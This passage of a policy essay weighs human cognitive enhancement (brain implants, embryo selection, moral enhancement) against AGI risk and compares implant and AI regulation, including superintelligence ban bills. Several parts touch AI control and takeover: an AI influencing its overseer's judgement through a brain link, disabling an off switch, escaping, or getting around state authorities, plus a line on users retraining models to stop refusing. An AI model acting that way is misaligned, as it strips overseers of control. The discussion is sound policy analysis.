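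The third premise is doubtful. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated in 2024 that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing or solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in about a billion bits a second. The estimate is based only on behaviour, so it may miss some mental activity. But if it is even roughly right, thinking is the slow part, and people can already type almost as fast as they think.

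Suppose an AI that runs a company makes 1,000 decisions an hour. Its human supervisor needs a minute to judge each one, plus ten seconds to read it and type a reply, so she can check 51 an hour. An implant that eliminated those ten seconds would let her check 60, which is 6% of the decisions instead of 5%. If the AI reasons better than she does, a minute may also be too short for her to tell whether a decision is good.

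People sometimes control others who know more than they do, as when patients dismiss surgeons or presidents overrule generals. They do this by getting second opinions, rewarding good results and keeping the power to sack someone, none of which requires a fast link between brain and computer. An off switch that the AI can't disable needs to carry only one bit. A link that also sends signals into the brain could make control harder, because the AI might influence the judgement of the person meant to control it.

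Musk could answer that the aim is to merge with AI, not to supervise it. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes this as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. But putting the AI inside someone's head does not solve the alignment problem. If the artificial part did nearly all the reasoning, the person would be in control only if that part reliably did what she wanted.

### What the implants do in 2026

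Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed from the neck down since 2016. In January 2024 a robot sewed electrode threads into the part of his brain that controls movement, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about it. The implant lets him play chess on a computer, but it does not help him choose his moves.

A newer trial is trying to restore speech. Kenneth Shock, who lost his voice to the nerve disease ALS, received an implant in January 2026. It detects the brain activity that goes with speaking, and software turns this into words in a copy of his old voice, according to Wyde (2026). Neuralink had reached 26 patients by the middle of the year, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). Mint's *Elon Musk says Neuralink plans high-volume brain chip production* reports that Musk had once said more than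 1,000 implants would be achievable by 2026.

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, is further behind. When it announced itself in January, it described an approach but no device. It wants to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years". Ultrasound has made some progress elsewhere. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed 3D picture of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. Aleph hopes to read thoughts from changes in blood flow, but these lag behind the firing of neurons by a second or more, a disadvantage for anyone who wants a faster link.

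These devices could greatly help people who can't move or speak, but none of them makes anyone reason better. If AI will surpass us within a few years and an implant that improves reasoning is decades away, Musk's first two premises support slowing AI down more than they support buying implants.

### Cleverer people to make AI safe

Yudkowsky and Soares do want to stop AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* sets out what they would do with the time that a halt would provide:

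1. Aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle, but today's researchers are nowhere near it and could not reliably tell if they had succeeded.
2. AI can't do the work for them, because an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.
3. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might solve it.
4. Such people would have human brains and human motives, so they would be far easier to trust than an AI.
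5. Therefore, once AI development has stopped, society should invest heavily in raising human intelligence.

Some advocates of raising human intelligence before building AGI compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning how to make gold. Unlike the alchemists' mistakes, which did little harm, a wrong theory of alignment might kill everyone before anyone could correct it. These advocates hope that smarter people would notice when they were fooling themselves.

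The second premise is less secure than it was. AI now produces mathematical proofs that a simple program can check line by line, so people can rely on the answer without trusting the AI. Alignment researchers could use such proofs wherever they can state a problem as a theorem. But nobody has stated "this system will not harm us" as a theorem, and a valid proof of the wrong statement would not show that the system is safe.

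Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several routes and admit that it might not work. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds two advantages that don't depend on solving alignment: cleverer people might design better treaties and institutions, and might speed up medicine enough that there was less reason to rush towards AGI. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, also expects human intelligence amplification to reduce the danger from AGI, but asks for counterarguments. One is that enhanced people would choose their own jobs, and if they worked on making AI systems more capable, as most AI researchers do today, they would bring the danger closer.

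### How much embryo selection can do

Embryo selection is the only genetic method on the market. After in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory ranks a couple's embryos by polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how much this should raise a child's IQ. They assumed that the genetic effects simply add up and that parents do not resemble each other genetically. They then checked the theory on simulated embryos, which they built from the real genomes of 919 young Greek men and randomly chosen partners from the same group. Siblings differ less than strangers do, and only half the variation in scores lies within a family. The expected gain over an average embryo is therefore

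gain = 15 × r × M / √2

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and M is how far the best of the embryos is likely to stand above their average, in standard deviations. M is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, so extra embryos soon make little difference. A better score helps more.

In 2019 the best polygenic score explained about 4% of the variation in IQ. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, says its September 2026 model explains about 19% among siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of the short test used to measure ability. The table gives the gains that Karavani and colleagues and Nucleus reported for five and ten embryos, and gains for two embryos calculated from the formula.

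| Expected gain in IQ points | Two embryos | Five embryos | Ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Nucleus, 2026 score | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The 14 IQ points that Nucleus advertises are the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, but parents who didn't test would not choose the worst. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting from ten embryos gains about 6 points. It notes that one person's score changes by 8 points on average between two tests taken a month apart. A typical IVF cycle produces five embryos, and many couples get only two or three.

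These are averages, and any particular child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues consider two average parents choosing among ten embryos, using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. Even if the score and the parents' own IQs together captured every genetic influence, the child's IQ would probably be between 88 and 125, with a one-in-four chance of being below average. They also studied 28 large families with adult children. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families. It adds that scores predict much less well for people without European ancestry, and that genes linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism.

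### Who is selling it

Parents in the United States can already buy embryo screening for intelligence. Nucleus, which competes with Orchid and Herasight, has raised about $32 million from investors including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. Screening can cost up to $50,000 on top of IVF, according to WYSU (2026). Britain bans selecting embryos for physical or cognitive traits, as Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) notes.

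Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus in September to stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence a year later.

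Nothing now on sale would produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes strong amplification as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. The best argument for embryo selection here is that a small average gain has a large effect at the top of the range. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If all of the 100,000 or so American babies born through IVF each year came from the best of ten embryos, and Nucleus's figures were right, the number above 145 would rise from about 135 to about 460. But nearly 5,000 such babies are already born in the United States each year without selection, and people with IQs in that range have not solved alignment.

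Larger gains would need methods that don't yet exist for people. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process for several generations in a laboratory dish. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that five rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Biologists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but nobody has shown that the technique is safe for a human child.

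### A halt lasting decades

An embryo chosen in December 2026 will be born in autumn 2027 and become an adult in 2045. A prodigy might do useful research by then, but most people would need until about 2050. If iterated selection took ten years to develop, the first children born through it would be old enough to do such research in the late 2050s. Leading forecasters expect AGI within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement can't arrive before AGI if AI development continues, which is why they say the AI companies have to shut down first.

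Whether such a long halt is worthwhile depends on how dangerous AGI would be without it. By Bostrom's figures, about 39% of people alive today would die during a twenty-year wait. Even if the wait removed all risk from AGI, today's population would benefit overall only if the starting risk was above about 38%. If only living people count, the laboratory leaders who put the risk at 5% should therefore reject the plan, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is nearly certain, should accept it. Someone who also counts future generations could accept the wait at a far lower starting risk, as long as the halt held and no other catastrophe happened first.

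Enhancing adults would be much quicker. The website lists proposals to edit genes in an adult's brain or link brains to computers, but the gene editing is still speculative, and the brain-computer links are no more promising than Musk's implants.

### Whether they could be trusted, and whether anyone may create them

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", and an enhanced person would be much less alien than an AI. But von Neumann, one of their examples, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, according to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine. He was exceptionally intelligent and had ordinary human motives, yet millions of people might have died if governments had followed his advice.

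They accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They propose enhancing people slowly, choosing those who are visibly altruistic and putting them in a well-designed institution. But nobody can see altruism in an embryo, so they would have to wait until the children had grown up to choose. Those not chosen would still be far cleverer than everyone else and have their own plans. Those chosen would decide how superintelligence enters the world, and nobody could check them if nobody else could follow their reasoning. They would be kind masters, in Pettit's sense, unless outsiders kept the power to veto their decisions.

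It might also be wrong to create a child for the purpose of saving humanity from AI. In 2000 an American couple used embryo selection to have a son, Adam Nash, whose umbilical cord blood could treat his sister's fatal disease. Many ethicists think this was acceptable because his parents also wanted him for himself. But Adam's cord blood was collected at birth, whereas a child meant to save humanity would grow up knowing what everyone expected. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) complains that embryo screening companies already push parents to help children compete from the first moments of life.

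Selection changes which child is born, so the child can't complain of having been selected, but that doesn't excuse pressuring the child later. Parents could reasonably hope that a gifted child would work on alignment, as some parents hope for a doctor, provided the child was free to become a violinist instead. A programme that respected this freedom would have to expect many of its children to do something else. If one in ten chose alignment, producing a hundred researchers would require raising a thousand children.

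### More intelligence without better morals

Persson and Savulescu would worry about the other nine hundred. In a 2008 article on the perils of cognitive enhancement, they argued that:

1. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same degree.
2. Science is putting the means of mass killing within reach of ever smaller groups.
3. A few people will always be willing to use them.
4. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science without making people better.
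5. Therefore it increases the risk of catastrophe unless moral enhancement comes with it.

Moral enhancement means using drugs, genetics or other biological methods to make people behave better. In *Unfit for the Future*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that we need it partly because harming people is easier than helping them. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will get the chance to save as many.

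The third premise holds even if very few people are malicious. Suppose one person in ten million would release an engineered plague if they could. The chance that at least one person with the skill is willing is about 0.01% when 1,000 people have it, and rises to about 63% when ten million do.

Persson and Savulescu accepted that there are also reasons in favour of enhancement, and did not claim that this settles the matter. Savulescu had argued in 2001 that parents ought to select the embryo likely to have the best life. The two positions are compatible, because a choice that is good for each child could be dangerous for everyone if millions of parents made it.

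### Harris on the freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris replied in a 2011 article on moral enhancement and freedom, quoting a line from *Paradise Lost* in which God says he made humanity able to stand, "though free to fall". Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what you could not help doing, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy morality. He would rather make people wiser through education and cognitive enhancement, since much harm comes from prejudice and from failing to foresee consequences.

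Persson and Savulescu answer that making someone kinder doesn't take away their freedom. Naturally gentle people can still hit someone, but they seldom want to. They add that freedom is not the only thing of value, and that if a treatment did stop a man from committing murder, his victim's life would be worth more than his freedom to kill. Both replies are good, but Harris's argument about wisdom is stronger. Eugenio Proto and colleagues reported in 2019 that groups with higher intelligence scores cooperated more in repeated games where cheating brought only short-term gains. But people who want to release a plague may not be making a mistake that greater intelligence would correct.

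A larger problem is that moral enhancement hardly works. In 2005 researchers reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting with money, but a 2020 replication with 677 participants found no such effect. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues found that the antidepressant citalopram made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. Whether that is a moral improvement depends on which moral theory is right.

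Even an effective treatment might not be enough. If it cured 90% of the would-be killers in the example above, the chance that at least one of the ten million skilled people was willing to kill would still be nearly 10%. Persson and Savulescu suggested that a safe treatment should be compulsory, because the people who need it most are the least likely to take it. A government that could enforce this on everyone would have the kind of unchecked power that makes AGI frightening.

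### Whether the argument also counts against AGI

If Persson and Savulescu's argument counts against cognitive enhancements such as brain implants, it counts more strongly against AGI. Enhanced children take twenty years to grow up, and each has only one body, whereas a company could release an AGI with an expert's knowledge of biology to ten million people in an afternoon.

One advantage of AGI over raising human intelligence is that developers can try to shape an AI's motives before anyone uses it. They already train their models to refuse to help with weapons. This training is a kind of moral enhancement, and Harris's objection has little force against it unless the AI is a being whose freedom matters, like Bradley and Saad's Emma. But the training is unreliable, and if a company lets anyone download a model, users can retrain it to stop refusing.

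### Which should come first

Differential technological development is the idea that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that make it safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. People can apply the idea without deciding whether AGI should ever exist, as long as they decide what should exist before it.

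Protective technologies should come first. They include faster vaccine production, stronger cyberdefences, better tests for AI systems and ways to detect a secret AI project. Persson and Savulescu should want these before cognitive enhancement as well, because they reduce the damage one malicious person can do and don't require changing anybody's character.

The role of cognitive enhancement is harder to settle, because smarter people would also speed up dangerous work. Suppose that at the current pace AGI would take ten years and the means of controlling it twelve, leaving a dangerous gap of two years. Enhancement that doubled the speed of both would cut these to five and six years, so AGI would still come first. If it doubled the speed of AGI research but tripled the speed of safety research, the means of control would take four years and be ready a year before AGI. Bostrom argued in his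 2014 book *Superintelligence* that enhancement might favour safety in this way. AGI developers can learn by trial and error, while safety researchers may have to be right the first time and so depend more on foresight. His argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

The recommended order is protection first, then cautious enhancement, and AGI last, if at all. AGI is advancing fastest and enhancement slowest. Investors and companies are unlikely to reverse this order by themselves, because a better AI model can earn money within months, while a more intelligent child can't start work for twenty years.

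## How laws and proposed rules weigh research, profit and power

Governments could slow AGI development to allow more time for protective technologies, but their laws currently restrict brain implants far more than AI. An American company needs two approvals before a surgeon can put a memory implant into one healthy volunteer, but it needs no federal approval to train a system it hopes will be an AGI. Laws and proposals in the two fields differ in which motives they restrain (curiosity, productivity, profit or power), who has to prove what, and who can refuse.

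### What an implant needs before the first operation

American law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect any function of the body, so a memory implant qualifies even when the user is healthy. The company first tests the implant in the laboratory and usually in animals. It then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an investigational device exemption, which is permission to try an unapproved device on people. The FDA can refuse if the expected benefits to the volunteers and the importance of the knowledge to be gained don't outweigh the risks.

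Regulators do refuse some applications. Reuters reported in March 2023 that the FDA had rejected Neuralink's first application a year earlier. The agency was worried about the lithium battery, whether the tiny wires might move around in the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. It gave its approval in May 2023, and Noland Arbaugh received his implant in January 2024.

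The second approval comes from an institutional review board, a committee of at least five people that must include someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may not take part in the decision. The volunteer must then agree to take part and can leave the trial at any time.

These rules restrain the pursuit of profit most, because an investor's return never counts in favour of a trial. Curiosity gets some weight because the importance of the knowledge counts, but it can't override a volunteer's refusal. A healthy volunteer has no illness for the implant to relieve, so the FDA would have little benefit to weigh against the danger of brain surgery.

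The rules barely address power. Under FDA regulations, review boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could reject a study of a memory implant because the implant might cause bleeding in the brain, but not because its success might start the rat race that Sparrow describes.

Devices that need no surgery often face weaker rules. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy* estimates that consumer firms make up 56% to 60% of neurotechnology companies. Many of their headbands and earbuds use much the same technology as medical devices, but the makers avoid the EU's medical rules by not making medical claims. One exception is equipment that sends electric current or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, which the EU regulates even when it has no medical purpose. The Centre thinks applying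 the full medical rules to every wellness device would be disproportionate, and suggests compulsory labelling, stricter limits on marketing claims and oversight at EU level.

Some governments want neurotechnology for industrial power. The Centre for Future Generations describes China's plan for brain-computer interfaces up to 2030 as focused more on breakthroughs, scale and global leadership than on clear limits. Chile, by contrast, has written protections for the brain into its constitution.

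### UNESCO and RAND on enhancement

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which took effect on 12 November 2025 (Smedley, 2025), deals directly with enhancement. All 194 member states negotiated it, but it doesn't bind them. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, states should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, as well as enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. They should also draw up guidance on which uses are acceptable, prohibited or subject to strict conditions.

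According to a guide to the Recommendation from three national commissions for UNESCO, healthy children with full cognitive function should not use neurotechnology to optimise their performance (paragraph 118), although it may help children with learning difficulties. Workers must actively opt in to its use and be able to opt out at any time (paragraph 124). Governments should not use it for social control (paragraph 75). To protect research, states should also invest in neurotechnology for the public good (paragraph 71) and offer grants and tax incentives for medical innovation (paragraph 79).

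Indirect pressure would be the hardest thing to prohibit. Suppose a bank never mentions brain-stimulating headsets but promotes whoever closes the most deals, and people who wear headsets close more. Every employee is then under pressure to wear one, even though no manager has asked them to. Taken literally, the Recommendation would require the state to stop the bank from rewarding results. A narrower reading would only stop employers from asking about headsets or favouring people who wear them, which would be practical but would leave the competitive pressure in place. A ban on enhancement that undermines identity is no easier to apply, because philosophers disagree about what a self is.

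The lack of legal force may not be permanent. According to Inside Privacy, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

Officials must be able to recognise enhancement before they can apply rules about it. RAND and the Centre for Future Generations offer a framework for distinguishing augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation, and describe technical signs that a brain-computer interface may be about to take users beyond the typical human range. They also use hypothetical scenarios to test how adequate existing regulation would be. This work prepares for regulation more than it restricts the technology, which is appropriate because the technology hardly works yet.

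RAND and UNESCO could classify the same implant differently. If an implant raised a healthy student's memory from very poor to average, RAND would not class it as augmentation, but it might well count as enhancement under UNESCO's guide, which covers improvement beyond what is therapeutically necessary.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, unlike UNESCO's Recommendation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's maker must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. No regulator has to approve the model beforehand, but the European Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

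Article 2 of the Act exempts AI that people develop and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions are sensible for most research, since a university that studies how a small model learns endangers nobody. But they rely on a distinction between research and use that fails for AGI. If the 5% laboratory trained its system only to find out whether it would work, and never meant to sell it, most duties under the Act would not apply, even though the system might escape. A company that does sell its model must address systemic risks throughout the model's life. The gap therefore matters most for a system that a developer keeps to itself, which is also the kind that could give a small group exclusive power.

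The same article exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds it. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU legislators had limited room to regulate these uses. The law therefore restricts commercial uses of AI while protecting research and state power.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 800 prominent people had signed the statement by the time one signatory wrote about it for RUSI, a British defence think tank. That signatory describes the second condition as "widespread public consent", a stricter test than buy-in.

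Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the moratorium in place by withholding agreement, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they had agreed. Scientists might also be unable to agree that a superintelligence is safe before anybody has built one, in which case the moratorium would become a ban. Supporters can reply that this would be the right result, because people shouldn't build a technology that nobody can show to be safe.

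Anthony Aguirre, whose institute organised the statement, had already proposed limits on computation in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He asked governments to cap the computation used to train an AI at about 10²⁷ operations, and to run it at about 10²⁰ operations a second. Inspectors can count chips and electricity more easily than they can measure intelligence. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run at the cap in three years would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computation. Governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to hold abilities steady.

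On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, that defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the "relevant human authorities". ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists these as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition avoids arguments about whether a system is truly general, but nobody can test whether a system meets it until that system exists. The draft therefore also restricts four skills that it treats as warning signs: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological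 weapons.

The draft makes unusually little allowance for good intentions. Someone who deliberately tries to build a superintelligence could not argue in defence that it was meant to produce benefits of any kind, or that the work was secondary to other research. The leaders of the 5% laboratory could go to prison for life even if they hoped to cure diseases. Reckless development would also be a crime. In judging recklessness, a court would give credit for precautions against creating a superintelligence but not for precautions designed to manage one afterwards, so the draft permits no level of risk from a superintelligence.

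ControlAI's draft would also make it a crime to automate AI research unless a person approves each important stage in advance. According to Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang of Meta said in November that upcoming models could automate such research. The draft differs most from the EU's Act in binding the Crown, which would make a secret government project as illegal as a commercial one.

The draft's restrictions on skills could reach well beyond superintelligence. A company that improved a coding assistant would probably make it better at hacking too, and the draft would then presume a substantial risk that the company had helped to create a superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or had unreasonably gone ahead. The Home Secretary would have to publish an assessment that justifies the required precautions and explains why they are thought to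 go no further than the danger requires, and review it at least every six months.

Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that no one could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as others. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, backed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused to support the bill, although Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it was considering narrower national security measures. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

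The American bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a moratorium on other advanced AI until a new federal department has rules in place. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This would put them in much the same position as drug companies. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

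The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would also prohibit AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that it already covers some existing models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes superintelligence as systems superior to humans in most domains, which would allow human-level AGI. Because the law would carry 20-year sentences, it has to define the term more clearly.

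Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the moratorium would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeded that threshold in 2023. Aguirre's cap is a hundred times higher. The bill is in committee. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Donald Trump would still have to sign the bill, and he has resisted much weaker oversight. In June he set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release.

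### Agreements between governments

A national ban would not stop a laboratory abroad, so the British and American bills would both commit their governments to seeking international agreements. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, proposes that a coalition of strong countries ban superintelligence at home and use the West's control over advanced chips to stop anyone else from building it. This would work without a global regulator, but only if China either agreed or remained short of chips, and China is working hard to make its own.

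On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a milder agreement, a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public good, including science and medicine.

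The compact would protect productivity and ask companies to be more open, but none of the four guardrails would let anyone stop a launch. Burnham has good evidence that the guardrails may not be enough, since Britain's AI Security Institute told him there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, although stepping in when AI goes wrong may sometimes require one.

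Timing is another difficulty. The Manchester summit is set for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and some developers expect AGI soon afterwards. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act. Even a weak agreement could be useful if it gave countries shared tests and a habit of reporting accidents, because a stricter treaty would need both.

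The United States is the biggest obstacle. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that Trump told the UN in September that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The American counterpart to Britain's institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

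Yet Trump has been willing to talk to China directly. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. None of this obliges either country to prove anything or lets either inspect the other, so for now it doesn't restrain either country's pursuit of power. The incident channel could at least stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

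### Limits that companies propose for themselves

AI companies have begun to propose their own rules. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

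This is close to the proactionary principle, because the government has to prove danger and the company doesn't have to prove safety. A judge might not consider a 5% chance of catastrophe imminent, and the government would depend on the laboratory for much of its evidence. One advantage of the draft over giving a regulator unlimited discretion is that a court can stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons.

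On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least in principle. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

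OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is appealing because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate.

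Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections are easy to check. If a laboratory halved the probability its model gave to each correct word, without changing which word the model ranked first, its perplexity would double from 8 to 16 and it would look weaker. It would still write exactly the same text if it always chose its top-ranked word. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A usable limit would need several measures, including tests of what a system can do, run by somebody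 other than the laboratories.

An agreement among AI companies to slow development might be illegal even if it were a good one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Antitrust law exists because companies that agree to produce less usually harm their customers. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a professional society that banned its engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The court ruled that competitors may not justify such an agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe.

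That is a reasonable rule, because firms could otherwise call almost any cartel a safety measure. Under it, a private agreement to pause would be legally risky, but companies may still pause on their own, and American law generally protects their right to jointly ask the government for rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limits itself.

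### Whether implants should face stricter rules

| | Enhancement implant in the US | AGI in the US and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before the first test | From the FDA and a review board | None required |
| Who must prove what | The company, that the benefits and knowledge outweigh the risks | EU: sellers of large models must assess and reduce the risks. US: pre-release checks are voluntary |
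| Who can say no | The FDA, the board and the volunteer | EU: the Commission can withdraw a model from the market. US: no federal body has to approve a launch |
| Work done purely for science | Needs the same approvals | Largely exempt from the EU's Act |

There are good reasons for some of the difference between how brain implants and AI are regulated. Every implant operation cuts into somebody's brain, while nearly all AI training runs hurt nobody. Regulators also have long experience with medical devices. Congress passed the main American law on them in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. And a company can try an implant on one volunteer, then on ten, and stop if something goes wrong, but it can't limit the risk to a few volunteers when it releases an AGI that might escape.

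A volunteer's own consent is essential because the volunteer's body is at risk, but that doesn't explain why a developer should need no permission to endanger billions of people who haven't consented.

Regulators' experience explains why the rules for AGI are weaker than those for medicine, but it is a poor reason to keep them weaker. Medical law improved after disasters because people survived to improve it, and an AGI disaster might leave no one to do so. Because AGI can't be tested in small trials, it needs different rules that are at least as strict. For example, a developer might have to show that its system passes tests in containment and convince reviewers who own no shares in the company.

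Implants should be compared with the largest training runs, since demanding a clinical trial for every chatbot would be absurd. The mismatch may also mean that the rules for implants are too strict, as a supporter of Max More's proactionary principle could argue.

### The case against strict AI rules

Enforcement may be the biggest practical problem. Regulators can easily find hospitals and surgeons, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy. A cap on computation works only while dangerous systems need enormous data centres, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation they need. A government that obeyed a treaty could also fall behind one that cheated. For now, though, the companies closest to AGI rely on huge sites that are hard to hide, so a cap might still delay AGI by several years, even if it eventually stopped working.

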